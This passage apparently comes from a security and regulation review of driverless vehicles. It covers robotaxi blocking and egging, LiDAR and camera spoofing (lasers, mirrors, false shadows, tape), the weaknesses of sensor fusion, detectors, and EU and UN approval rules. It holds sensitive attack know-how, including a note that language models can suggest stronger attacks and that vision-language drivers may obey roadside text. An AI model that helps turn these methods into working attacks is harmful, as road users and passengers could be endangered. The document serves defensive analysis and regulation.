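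One man in Denver appears to have carried out a longer series of attacks. Stumpf, in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, cites a police report that links him to about 30 eggings since Waymo began offering rides there in September 2026. He reportedly blocked the cars with a Toyota and traffic cones, then threw eggs at them. His motive is unknown. The Toyota belongs to a company that supplies cars to drivers for the ride-hailing service Lyft, a competitor of Waymo, which has led to speculation that he sees driverless taxis as a threat to his income.

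The reports differ on the cost. Stumpf gives up to $2,000 for cleaning and adds that Waymo had to take the cars out of service. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, gives roughly $2,000 in total, just after mentioning seven eggings in October. That total comes to about $67 each if it covers all 30, or about $290 each if it covers only the seven. Neither report's figure appears to include lost fares or the delay to other traffic.

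The district attorney's office declined to press charges. "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed," its spokesman said. The office was still collecting evidence of possible damage and discussing with the city attorney how to make the man stop. Prosecutors were therefore judging the act mainly by the damage to the car's bodywork, but for a safety engineer the blocking matters more than the eggs, because it can strand a car in traffic without damaging it.

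Average rates are misleading for attacks like these because they hide how concentrated the attacks are. Thirty eggings of Waymo cars in roughly 11 weeks all happened in a single service area of 60 square miles, apparently because one person kept looking for the cars. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, by Stumpf's figures, so the average across the whole fleet would be one egging for every 1.5 million miles.

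The most destructive attacks have required no understanding of automation. During protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles in June 2025, people set at least five Waymo cars on fire. Burning lithium-ion batteries give off toxic gas, so the fires also put firefighters and bystanders at risk. Tangermann also mentions slashed tyres and graffiti in earlier incidents.

Deliberate blinding of a driverless taxi's sensors is much harder to establish. Spray paint or egg over a lens would blind a sensor, but it is unclear from the reports of graffiti and of the Denver eggings whether any sensor stopped working. Tangermann writes that protesters obstruct the cars' cameras with cones, but the same article attributes the Denver stops to the cars treating cones as marking areas they must not enter, which would mean the cameras were working. There is no well-documented case of anyone dazzling a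 driverless taxi with a laser in ordinary traffic.

### When the safe response is dangerous

Stopping is a sensible default because a stationary car has no kinetic energy to injure anyone, and because the ADS often cannot identify the cause of a problem. Moving off again can be worse. In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about six metres. A planner that kept the car stopped while an unexplained object was touching it would have prevented the dragging, but it would also keep the car stopped if someone placed a cone on it.

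People can exploit a driverless car's caution to trap a passenger. In San Francisco, two men stood in front of a Waymo and asked the woman inside for her number, as 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* reports. The car correctly did not drive into them, so she could not leave without getting out beside them. In a more violent attack in January 2026, a man pounded on the windows of a Waymo with three people inside and shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot, according to The Autopian's *Waymo incident that trapped harassed passengers in car is a reminder*. One passenger, Doug Fulop, believed the man would have broken through if he had kept hitting the same window.

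A human driver might have reversed, steered around the man or edged forward until he moved. People avoid stepping in front of an ordinary car partly because they cannot be sure the driver will stop. An ADS that always stops removes that uncertainty, but one that sometimes kept moving forward would eventually injure somebody who had fallen or was slow to move. Reversing along a path that the sensors show to be clear is safer, but it doesn't work when there is traffic behind or people surround the car.

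San Francisco's police and fire departments counted 55 incidents in six months of 2023 in which driverless cars got in the way of rescue operations, KQED reported. Some cars blocked fire station driveways, and others ran over hoses or failed to move for crews. These were malfunctions, not attacks, but a car stranded deliberately could obstruct crews in the same way. A fire engine averaging 40 km/h takes three minutes to cover two kilometres, so a three-minute delay at a blocked street would double that time.

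Remote staff cannot always clear the road. In 2022, a group of Cruise cars stopped together and blocked traffic for hours until people came and drove them away, according to The Drive's *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones*. Someone who deliberately stopped several cars at once could cause the same delay.

The danger of a stop in a live lane depends mostly on the speed of the traffic and how far ahead drivers can see. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on a dry road needs about 35 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 98 metres from 100 km/h. If a taxi has stopped just beyond a bend and comes into view only 60 metres ahead, this driver could stop about 25 metres short of it from 50 km/h, but would hit it at about 82 km/h if travelling at 100 km/h.

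### Attackers on the street and in research papers

The table compares the people in these cases with the attacker in a typical study of sensor spoofing.

| Attacker | Aim | Skill and equipment | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car thief using the wiring | Money | Little skill with a bought device | Hundreds of cars in Japan alone |
| Owner defeating driver monitoring | Convenience | A weight on the wheel | Unknown |
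| San Francisco protesters | Publicity and disruption | A traffic cone | Dozens of cars in a few months |
| Denver man | Unknown | A car, cones and eggs | About 30 eggings in under three months |
| Harasser of passengers | Intimidation or contact | None | A few publicised cases, no count |
| Attacker in a spoofing study | Collision, sudden braking or leaving the lane | Often expert, with laboratory equipment and knowledge of the software | No confirmed case of a deliberate crash |

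Researchers usually choose a result, such as a collision, and assume the attacker has whatever knowledge is needed to cause it. This is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, because a defence that works against an expert should also work against a beginner, but it predicts people's behaviour poorly. Most of the attackers in the table wanted the car, its passenger's attention or an audience, and would have gained nothing from a crash.

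Skill also matters less than the papers suggest. Placing a cone takes no skill, and the wiring attack stopped requiring any once someone packaged it in a device and sold it to people who did not need to understand how it worked.

The street cases have their own bias because they come mainly from places where many driverless taxis operate and bystanders film them. The press also probably reports a larger share of visible attacks, such as a cone placed on a bonnet, than of concealed ones, such as a device hidden behind a panel, because visible attacks make better pictures.

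### Whether anyone has spoofed a car into a crash

As of early December 2026, there was no confirmed public case of anyone spoofing a road vehicle's sensors to cause a crash. False satellite signals have, however, reached cars. In April 2024, while Israel was disrupting satellite positioning to defend against missiles and drones, navigation apps placed drivers in Tel Aviv in Beirut. The interference was not aimed at their cars, and the drivers could see where they were.

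The absence of known crashes caused by attacks is informative only to the extent that people would recognise such a crash. An attack that burns a car is obvious, but one that makes a car brake for a false echo looks like a software problem. Such problems are common. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2022 after 354 complaints of unexpected braking in Teslas, and a few attacks among them would have been hard to identify. Driverless taxi operators record sensor data and could check it for contradictions between sensors, but outsiders rarely see the recordings. Even an operator might notice little wrong if an attacker slowly shifted a car's satellite-derived position.

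Waymo's mileage gives a rough upper limit on the rate of crashes caused by spoofing. Its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by December 2026, according to Stumpf. If every such crash came to light and the crashes happened at random, having none in that distance would put the rate below about one per 90 million miles, with 95% confidence. At 4 million miles a week, that still allows one crash roughly every five months. If investigators recognised only one such crash in ten, the limit would rise to one per 9 million miles, or about one every 16 days. Attackers do not act at random, so even these limits apply only while their interest and abilities stay the same.

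The absence of cases is therefore decent evidence that spoofed crashes have not been frequent, and it justifies putting more effort now into blocked cars than into lasers. It is much weaker evidence about the future. Koscher and colleagues controlled a car with false CAN messages in 2010, but Toyota GB dates the marked rise in thefts to 2019 or 2020. For most of that decade, a lack of known thefts would have looked reassuring. Thefts rose once criminals could buy a device and make money with it. Thieves cannot yet make money in a comparable way by spoofing a LiDAR, though a fraudster who wanted a taxi to brake suddenly for an insurance claim would have a motive.

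## Tests on newer sensors and complete driving systems, 2023 to 2026

Nobody has confirmed that spoofing caused a crash on a public road, so the evidence on whether it would comes from tests. Many earlier tests ended once a LiDAR had reported false points or a neural network had mislabelled a sign. A car can still correct such an error before it brakes or steers, for example by using data from another sensor. Since 2023, researchers have tested newer sensors and larger parts of the driving software, and have looked more closely at how cars process false sensor data before braking.

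### Following an error through the car

Zhang and colleagues trace this route with an error propagation graph, drawn by hand for each attack they surveyed. Arrows connect nodes that represent the attack itself, such as a laser aimed at a LiDAR, an error inside the system, such as a phantom object, or a physical result, such as hard braking. An error spreads along an arrow only if that arrow's condition is met.

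Many of the conditions depend on three properties of the error:

| Property | Lowest grade | Middle grade | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | The attacker cannot control the error | The attacker can aim it, but with considerable uncertainty | The attacker controls it reliably |
| Continuity | It lasts for one frame of sensor data | It affects several frames, with gaps | It appears in every frame |
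| Distance from the car | Close enough to need an immediate response | Near enough to matter soon | Too far away to affect the car directly |

An error's grades normally stay the same from one stage to the next. An attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames gets at most the middle grade for continuity. An error leads to hard braking or a collision only if it is close to a moving car. If the system fuses data from several sensors, the false reading must also outweigh the other sensors.

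Because of tracking, an unreliable attack may be good enough to sustain a phantom object but not to hide a real one. Suppose the tracking software drops an object after five consecutive frames without a detection, and an attack works in 60% of frames, independently each time. Once the software is tracking a phantom, it drops it only if the attack fails in five consecutive frames, and the chance of that in any five frames is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. To make the software drop a real pedestrian, the attack has to work in five consecutive frames, which has a chance of 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Even if the attack worked in 90% of frames, that chance would be only 59%.

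### A phantom vehicle in the graph

The graph for a phantom vehicle has two routes from the laser to the brakes. The direct route needs a phantom just in front of the car. The other, through tracking and prediction, is longer but more feasible. On this route, the tracking software accepts a phantom with only the middle grade of continuity, then fills the gaps, which raises the continuity to the highest grade, as the prediction software requires. The prediction software can then forecast an imminent collision with a distant phantom. For example, a phantom 40 metres ahead in the next lane might seem to drift sideways at one metre per second. In three seconds it would move three metres, into the car's own lane, while a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover 42 metres. The planner would brake for a collision predicted to happen three seconds later.

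Zhang and colleagues consider the longer route achievable with existing spoofing equipment. They inferred this from the rules of the graph, as their own experiments tested other attacks. Two experts drew each graph independently and then settled their differences, and 15 security researchers checked graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six measures, but only 53% approved of how the graphs handle uncertainty. An engineer can use the graphs to find where an attack is likely to fail, but not to calculate how often it would succeed, because they contain no probabilities.

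### Why an attack on one component may not affect the car

Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the survey, researchers had tested only four against a system with sensor fusion. The published success rates of the other 55 are weak evidence of how well those attacks would work on a car that compares data from different sensors. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies from 2019 to 2025 and found that only 15 included real-world testing.

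Distance often limits these attacks. A car brakes hard only for something near, and a near object is harder to fake or hide because the sensor records it in more detail. The number of LiDAR points on an object is inversely proportional to the square of its distance, so an object that returns 60 points at 40 metres would return more than 3,800 at five metres. One attack hid objects as close as five metres from certain LiDARs, but it became less effective as the objects came closer.

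Assumptions about what the attacker knows can be just as unrealistic. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an attack that distorts LiDAR data by falsifying the car's satellite position. To calculate which false positions to use, the attacker would need the victim's LiDAR data, which somebody outside the car is unlikely to have.

Test systems are also simpler than real ones. Researchers often connect published networks for detection, tracking and prediction, but commercial-scale software has extra rules. When an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings, Baidu's Apollo uses the neural predictor that earlier research had deceived. Otherwise it relies mainly on the lanes. It also smooths each object's path, and it may not predict any movement for an object that is barely moving. In an attack published in 2024, objects placed around a parked car made the prediction software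 forecast that the car would move, and the planner braked to give way. Apollo would not have predicted that a parked car would move, but other driving systems might.

Some errors grow as they pass through the driving software. In an experiment on recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues changed the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracking software treated the motorcycle as a new object and discarded the car's history, which left too little data to predict where the vehicle was going. In another experiment, an error of less than a metre in the automated car's estimate of its own position made the software predict that another vehicle would accelerate towards it. The researchers put these errors directly into the data, so the experiments do not show that an attacker could cause them on a road.

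A few studies have traced the effects of an attack through to the car's movements. *π-Jack*, published in 2024, tested an attack on software that estimates distance from a single camera image. Such software relies on perspective cues, which objects placed in the scene can distort. The attack increased the average distance error by more than 14 metres, about as far as a car travels in one second at 50 km/h. In simulation, the car made unsafe lane changes, braked suddenly and crashed. The result applies mainly to cars that depend on cameras to estimate distance, because LiDAR measures distance directly.

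*Beyond the Glow* tested how luminous road markers affect lane-detection networks. The networks failed about a third of the time in the best cases and completely in the worst. Tests with a device running OpenPilot, the open-source lane-centring system, confirmed the risk.

Most tests of whole systems still take place in simulation because testing real vehicles is expensive and dangerous. At USENIX's *VehicleSec '25 Demo and Poster Session* (2025), Tsuruoka and colleagues demonstrated how to build a test vehicle with open-source driving software and computer-controlled steering and brakes, so that researchers can follow an attack from the sensor to the controls outside simulation.

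Planning an attack on a whole system takes expertise in several fields, but language models can already do part of the work. Zhang and colleagues gave three models from 2025 the text of each paper and asked them to draw the graph. Between 65% and 70% of the graphs had no errors. The models also suggested stronger attacks, and experts judged at least 80% of these valid. Newer models would probably do better. A threat analysis that adds points for expertise may therefore come to overstate how hard an attack is to plan, although a language model does not make it easier to keep a laser on a moving car.

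### LiDARs with less predictable pulses

Many newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses, which scatters an attacker's false points. By the range formula, errors of up to 200 nanoseconds in the attacker's guess about a pulse's timing spread points meant for one place over 30 metres. Some also give each pulse a recognisable form, called a fingerprint.

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues tested spoofing against this newer generation in 2024. Drawing on their work, Zhang and colleagues conclude that spoofing is feasible on certain hardware, but that the attacker can place only a limited number of points within a narrow angle. They also conclude that the new protections reduce the effect further, but warn that a stronger attacker can adapt to them. Hiding an object needs less accuracy than creating one, since even scattered false echoes can mask the real ones.

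Other researchers have attacked the LiDAR's electronics with electromagnetic interference, which can disturb several of its components. In a 2025 study, the interference both altered the sensor's data and switched the sensor off. Fingerprinting the LiDAR's light does not protect the circuits behind the receiver from this interference.

The early tests used stationary targets. *Exploring novel security vulnerabilities and their safety implications in sensors and perception* (Sato, 2024) examined attacks in closed-loop driving, where the car's response changes what its sensors measure next. In 2025, Sato and colleagues studied LiDAR spoofing at driving speed and over long distances. A moving target is therefore no longer enough reason to dismiss a laser attack, though aiming still adds to the effort.

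### Mirrors, shadows and tape

Random timing and fingerprints do not help if the false echo is the sensor's own light. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, introduced a cheap attack that uses mirrors. A LiDAR assumes that each pulse travels in a straight line, so it places a reflected object behind the mirror:

apparent distance = distance to the mirror + distance from the mirror to the object

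If a mirror is 20 metres from the car and a parked van is 12 metres from the mirror, the van appears to be 32 metres away in the direction of the mirror. The pulse is genuine, so nothing about it would make the receiver reject it.

*MirrorGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence, considers a flat mirror board beside the road that makes a phantom obstacle appear in the car's path. The board may reflect a parked vehicle or the approaching car. In the simplest case, when the mirror directly faces the car, the car's reflection appears twice as far away as the mirror and approaches at twice the car's speed. Tracking software would track the reflection as an oncoming vehicle travelling at the same speed as the car.

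The attacker needs roadside access but no electronics or contact with the car, so a mirror attack would probably rate as much more feasible than a laser attack under the attack potential method. The main limit is precision, because the attacker sets up the mirror in advance and cannot control the car's speed or exact path, which affect where the phantom appears and for how long. A camera may also pick up the reflection, in which case comparing the two sensors would not necessarily expose the attack.

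The occlusion check proposed in 2020 relies on the empty region, or shadow, that a solid object leaves behind it in LiDAR data. Detection networks also learn to use shadows to detect objects. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues misled these networks by using materials that LiDAR measures poorly to create false shadows, and they also proposed a defence. Because attackers can create false shadows, the occlusion check treats shadows as stronger evidence of a real object than they are.

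Some newer attacks on signs are harder for people to notice than the stickers of 2017. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes reflective patches that affect sign recognition only when headlights shine on them at night, and flickering light that produces stripes in a camera image but looks normal to a person. Passers-by and road crews might not report either one.

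At the VehicleSec conference in August 2026, researchers from Munich presented a "perspective-shift" attack on LiDAR and cameras. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) explains that the attacker places a particular tape over the sensor. The attacker must touch the car, but both kinds of sensor are accessible from outside, and Laskov doubts that owners often check them for tape.

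Opaque tape blinds a camera, but blockage detection can detect it. A layer that shifts the view could be harder to detect because the data might remain clear while objects appeared in the wrong place. A sideways shift of one degree would make a car 50 metres ahead appear about 0.9 metres to one side, which could put it on the edge of its lane. The other sensors would still show the car in the right place, so comparing data between sensors is a natural defence, as is inspecting the sensors before each work shift.

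### Whether fusion protects the car

If a laser removes a pedestrian from the LiDAR data, a car that fuses LiDAR and camera data may still detect the person with its camera. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) examined an attacker who could corrupt one sensor in a car with several, and found that attacks on the camera alone had limited effect. Zhang and colleagues also cite benchmark results in which fusion made systems more robust to attacks on a single sensor.

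Having several sensors doesn't protect a car equally against every attack, though. *What Would Trojans Do?* identifies LiDAR as a component whose failure undermines the security of the whole system, and tests five attacks on it using simulators and recorded data. A car that relies on LiDAR over its other sensors to judge distance is less protected against a LiDAR attack than one might expect from the number of sensors it has.

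The frustum attack places false LiDAR points where they agree with the camera image. A camera shows an object's direction much better than its distance, so the box that a network draws around a car in an image corresponds to a widening region of space, called a frustum, and the car could be anywhere inside it. False points within the frustum match the box even if they are at the wrong distance. Gupta and Passerone describe tests on three LiDAR-only models and five that combined LiDAR with a camera. All eight were vulnerable, although simpler LiDAR spoofing had failed to disrupt camera-LiDAR fusion.

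Khan and colleagues argue that sensor fusion creates new weaknesses, because an attacker can target the rules that reconcile the sensors' readings. The frustum attack only partly supports this. It shows that fusion can fail to correct a false LiDAR reading, but a car with LiDAR alone would be vulnerable too.

Delay is a better example of a weakness that comes from combining sensors. Fusion relies on the camera and LiDAR data describing the same moment. If the LiDAR data are one second late, a car travelling at 50 km/h has moved 14 metres, and the system combines two different scenes. When Zhang and colleagues delayed recorded LiDAR data by one second, a widely used fusion network missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. The camera data were up to date, so adding the late LiDAR data had made detection worse. Some published attacks slow processing by more than eight seconds, but a car could avoid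 much of the danger by discarding data that arrive too late.

Khan and colleagues also simulated a coordinated attack on a camera and a LiDAR. They inserted a picture of a pedestrian into a camera image and a matching cluster of points into the LiDAR data. The detection software, PointPillars, reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave a real car in the scene. This result shows only that PointPillars accepts a realistic cluster of false points. They present it as proof that a coordinated attack can defeat fusion, but their own paper lists PointPillars among the networks that process only LiDAR data, so the inserted picture could not have affected the result. The simulation also assumed that the attacker could place every point perfectly, and the researchers do not claim that the attack would work on a road.

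The strongest evidence that one physical attack can defeat two sensors is still the 3D-printed cone of 2021, which both camera and LiDAR software missed. Such attacks are rare in the literature. Only seven of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed attacked a system with fusion, and some of those manipulated just one sensor. Sixteen of the 48 proposed fusion as a defence, generally without testing whether it would stop the attack. On present evidence, fusion stops many attackers who ignore it and forces the others to learn how it works. A manufacturer has to show that its own fusion rules withstand a particular attack before counting them as a safeguard against it.

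### Checking for contradictions

Fusion produces a single estimate even when the sensors disagree. A consistency check looks for that disagreement so the car can respond. The checks in the table use different kinds of evidence, and each can miss an attack or raise a false alarm.

| Evidence | Sign of an attack | What the check can miss | Harmless cause of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics of one sensor | Road visible behind a solid object | False points with a matching shadow | Glass or a wire fence |
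| Earlier frames | An object appears suddenly or jumps | A slow, smooth change | A child running out from behind a van |
| Another sensor | LiDAR detects an object that the camera does not | One object that deceives both | Darkness, fog or a blocked view |
| A map | A lane or sign differs from the map | An attack that also falsifies the car's position | Roadworks or an outdated map |
| Other vehicles | Nearby cars do not detect the object | False reports from a compromised car | A different viewpoint |

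The main difficulty, shown in the last column, is that sensors measure different things and so often disagree when nobody is attacking them. If the car ignores small disagreements, an attacker can keep the disagreement small enough to be ignored, but if it reacts to all of them, it will keep slowing down for glass and fog.

Vanderbilt University's *Blinded by the Beam* (2026) describes a detector for laser attacks that runs on a compact computer and is over 90% accurate. It uses simple image statistics to find obvious bright marks and geometric features to find subtler interference. That accuracy is promising for a small device but too low for a car to brake on a single alarm. If one clean image in 20 set off a false alarm, a camera taking ten images a second would produce one every two seconds. Waiting for several alarms in a row would remove random errors, but glare and road spray could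 still cause false alarms because they can last for many frames.

Because attacks are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and raises one false alarm per 1,000 hours of driving, and a car meets an attack once in 100,000 hours. In that time, the detector would raise about 100 false alarms and 0.9 true ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. The car's first response therefore has to be safe when nothing is wrong. Slowing gradually and leaving a larger gap would usually be safe, but an emergency stop on a motorway would not.

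An attack may also take effect before a comparison between sensors detects it. USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026) describes such an attack on drones by Han and Kim. A drone's flight controls respond immediately to its gyroscope, but the software that estimates its position detects a false gyroscope reading only after slower satellite updates arrive. Han and Kim used this delay to steer drones into a target area with a radius of 10 metres in more than 85% of attempts, despite an advanced anomaly detector. Cars have different controls, but the same problem could arise if an emergency brake acts on one sensor before its reading has been compared with the others.

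A detector that scores well in tests may still fail against a determined attacker. In another paper at the conference, Lazeski and colleagues examined detectors for false CAN messages. Many of the standard datasets contained only simple attacks that were easy to tell from normal traffic, so the detectors learned quirks of the data instead of signs of an attack. The results are preliminary and concern one type of network detector, but a detector for sensor attacks could have the same flaw if its designers test it only on attacks they already know.

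The car can also limit the harm from an attack it fails to detect. Ka, Yeke and colleagues developed a system for cars that receive radio warnings of hard braking from vehicles ahead. In simulation, it detected 88.3% of false warnings and raised false alarms in 0.9% of genuine cases. It also capped how strongly the car could respond, and the average severity of braking fell by 75%. A similar cap could limit the response to a phantom object that only one sensor detects, but it would lengthen the stopping distance if the object were real.

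### When one network does most of the driving

The error propagation graph of Zhang and colleagues does not cover end-to-end driving models, in which one network turns sensor data into a path or steering and braking commands. It also does not cover designs built on vision-language models, which are trained on images and text and can describe a scene in words.

An end-to-end network may never produce a list of objects, so an engineer cannot look for where a phantom object entered the list or test whether tracking removed it. Known defences are also harder to add, because an occlusion check, for example, needs a detected object.

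Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri argue in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that the trend towards such designs increases the risk, because an error in perception can directly change the controls. They are particularly concerned about systems that rely on cameras alone. However, such designs could also be more resistant to some attacks. For example, a network that considers the whole scene over several seconds might ignore a sticker that misleads a network looking only at the sign. Which effect is larger depends on the model and its training, and cannot be determined from attack success rates on modular systems.

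Attacks on bird's-eye-view detectors offer some indirect evidence. These networks combine images from several cameras into a single view from above, which some planning systems build on. Gupta and Passerone describe posters resembling ordinary road surface that make such detectors report objects that are not there. The attack worked across different detectors and scenes, and its developers also tested it physically. A second attack left the target vehicles unaltered but placed objects elsewhere in the scene. Several detectors performed worse because they relied too heavily on the surroundings. Using more context therefore does not automatically protect a detector, because an attacker can change the context too.

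Vision-language models might also treat words on a roadside board as information about how to drive. Engineers would need to test this separately from misread speed limits, because a model could read every word correctly and still give the board's text too much weight in driving decisions. The hazard also depends on the model's role, since in a design like Waymo's, immediate braking does not rely on the language-trained network.

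For any of these designs, the most informative test compares complete drives with and without the attack and records collisions, lane departures and needless stops. It requires the whole vehicle or a realistic simulation of it, including the safeguards outside the network, but not access to the network's internal steps. For example, a separate layer that checks trajectories can reject a path that would hit a detected pedestrian, but if it relies on the same perception as the network and that perception misses the pedestrian, it will approve the path.

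## Approval rules for driverless vehicles, 2021 to 2026

Comparing complete drives with and without an attack is expensive, so manufacturers are more likely to do it if they cannot sell the car otherwise. Since 2021, regulators in Europe and at the United Nations have written rules for approving self-driving cars. These rules mostly set general duties to make the car safe, and how much protection they require against attacks using lasers, tape or traffic cones depends largely on how an authority interprets them.

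UN Regulation 157, from 2021, covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself while a person stays available to take over. That person is part of the fallback if something blinds the camera. Cars without a driver lack that part of the fallback, so they needed a different rule.

### What the European Union requires

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies to driverless vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a predefined route, and to cars that park themselves. The table shows the requirements most relevant to physical attacks.

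| Subject | Requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor blockage | Handle foreseeable critical scenarios, such as "low sunlight glaring cameras" | Whether glare that somebody causes deliberately counts |
| Tampering | Protect the ADS from "unauthorised access in accordance with UN Regulation No 155" | Attacks that need no access |
| Misuse | Consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse/errors by the vehicle occupants and other road users" | Whether a hostile act is misuse |
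| Obstruction | Detect and respond to obstacles such as debris and lost cargo | An object that somebody puts on the car |
| Fallback | Stop "in the safest possible place" | How safe that place has to be |
| Records | Log each minimal risk manoeuvre with its time, position and, as appropriate, reason | Whether the obstacle was real, because the required data do not include sensor recordings |

None of the performance requirements mentions a person who deliberately blinds or deceives a sensor. However, the Commission's misuse clause, which includes other road users, is broader than the one in ISO 21448 because it does not exclude use intended to cause harm. Since protesters in San Francisco put cones on the bonnets of driverless cars in 2023, a manufacturer would struggle to argue that such an act was unforeseeable. It could argue that the protesters were attacking the car rather than misusing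 it, and the regulation's definitions do not settle the point.

The fallback rules could help an attacker keep a car stopped. A car in a minimal risk condition may leave it only after self-checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone, so a cone left in place could hold the car there. The regulation also lets an operator, on board or remote, request that a stopped car move to a better place at up to 6 km/h. At that speed it would cover 20 metres in 12 seconds, enough to clear many junctions. But this option applies after a minimal risk manoeuvre, and a taxi that fails to set off at a green light may not have begun one.

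If the manufacturer's safety plan includes remote staff, passengers must be able to call them by audio and video, and the staff must be able to see inside and around the vehicle. The regulation also requires a control that lets passengers ask the vehicle to stop, but access to remote staff would be more helpful to somebody trapped by people outside.

In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added detailed rules for automated valet parking. The rules prepare for unlimited sales of cars with this feature, whereas the EU's small-series scheme for driverless vehicles allows 1,500 registrations of each type a year. In one of the fixed test scenarios, testers place an object beside a parked car, check that the car does not set off, and then remove the object. This is close to a test of blocking, although an object on the street might not be removed.

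A valet-parking car that detects misuse or damage must go directly to a minimal risk condition. This is reasonable in a car park, where the speed limit for these systems is 30 km/h, but on a main road it would give an attacker an easy way to stop traffic. The amendment also requires manufacturers to ensure the security of any outside information the car relies on, including data from sensors installed in the car park, which are outside the scope of ISO/SAE 21434.

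### The UN rules adopted in June 2026

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations of their kind. The rules come in two texts because countries belong to different agreements. UN Regulation 185 is for members of a 1958 agreement, which recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for members of a 1998 agreement, which must each bring it into national law.

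Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the global regulation relies on a safety case instead of a single measure of performance. In a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), Japan's delegate similarly said that both texts depend less on strict tests with pass marks than on a safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service.

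A safety management system is how a company organises its safety work, including who makes decisions, what training they have and how warnings reach them. If a taxi operator learns that somebody is shining a laser at its cars, for example, the system should get that report to an engineer who can act on it. The safety case should already cover how the car copes with a dazzled camera. Monitoring in service should then show whether the safety case holds on the road, and the company should revise it if it does not.

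Regulation 155 requires a parallel management system for cybersecurity, and the results of both belong in the safety case. A developer can cite a car's Regulation 155 approval as evidence that forging a brake message is difficult. The approval is much weaker evidence about attacks that blind a camera, because Annex 5 of the regulation barely covers sensors. The EU's application form for driverless vehicles has a field for the cybersecurity approval number, and an assessor who sees it filled in might wrongly assume that somebody has analysed every kind of attack.

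Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the draft required an ADS to drive no worse than a careful, competent person would. Whether a car under attack meets this standard depends on the attack. A laser can dazzle a careful driver too, so a car that brakes safely when its camera fails may do at least as well. But a false LiDAR echo would not affect a human driver, who would also probably read a speed limit sign altered with tape correctly and could get out to remove a cone.

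### Where a car stops and what its maker reports

According to proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks the forum's papers, the performance requirements specify when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition (the UN's term for a minimal risk condition), but not how it gets there or what the end state is. Under the guidance, the car is expected to be fully stopped with the parking brake on.

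SAE International proposed clarifying that a car must aim for a safe location when it leaves the conditions it was designed for, whether or not a person is available to take over, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). In September the United Kingdom was still asking what a car must do after it has stopped, according to papers collected by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). These questions matter more for attacks than for faults because an attacker can choose a place where the car has nowhere safe to stop.

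Regulation 185 also has a requirement about unreasonable disruption to traffic. Under British guidance on it, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a car may still slow for traffic lights or wait to turn. Blocking a lane for half an hour because of a protester's cone goes beyond such ordinary delays. An authority could blame the protester or ask why the operator had no way to move the car.

Reporting has a similar gap. A proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would explain a reportable performance issue as a deviation, degradation or limitation that affects the car's ability to drive. This covers a laser that removes part of the LiDAR's view, but does not obviously cover a taxi that correctly detects a cone and waits, so a manufacturer could decide it has nothing to report under this heading.

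SAE International suggested judging such issues by their frequency and severity. For attacks as concentrated as the Denver eggings, the result would depend on the area over which the company calculates the frequency.

Investigators may also struggle to establish that an attack took place. In October 2026 Japan warned that when one AI model does the whole driving task, it is difficult to reproduce a failure or find its root cause. Japan proposed identifying the problems before considering amendments.

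The guidance document adds no obligations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest adoption date, so manufacturers may have to prepare their first applications using a draft.

### The proposal to amend Regulation 155

Remote staff are often the only people who can release a stranded taxi quickly, so attackers have reason to target their workstations. An attacker who takes over the operator's computers may be able to send the car unauthorised requests that look legitimate. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage risks from their suppliers, but a taxi operator is a customer, not a supplier. In April 2026 the United Kingdom proposed changing Annex 5 of the regulation to address the risk from operators' systems.

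Under the British plan, described in papers collected by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), manufacturers would identify the risks that operators create and tell operators the minimum security their workstations need. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), the amendment covers false messages, malicious code, denial of service, unauthorised access and Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many senders. Securing workstations against these attacks would help remote staff to release a blocked car, but it would not protect the car's cameras from an attack with a lamp.

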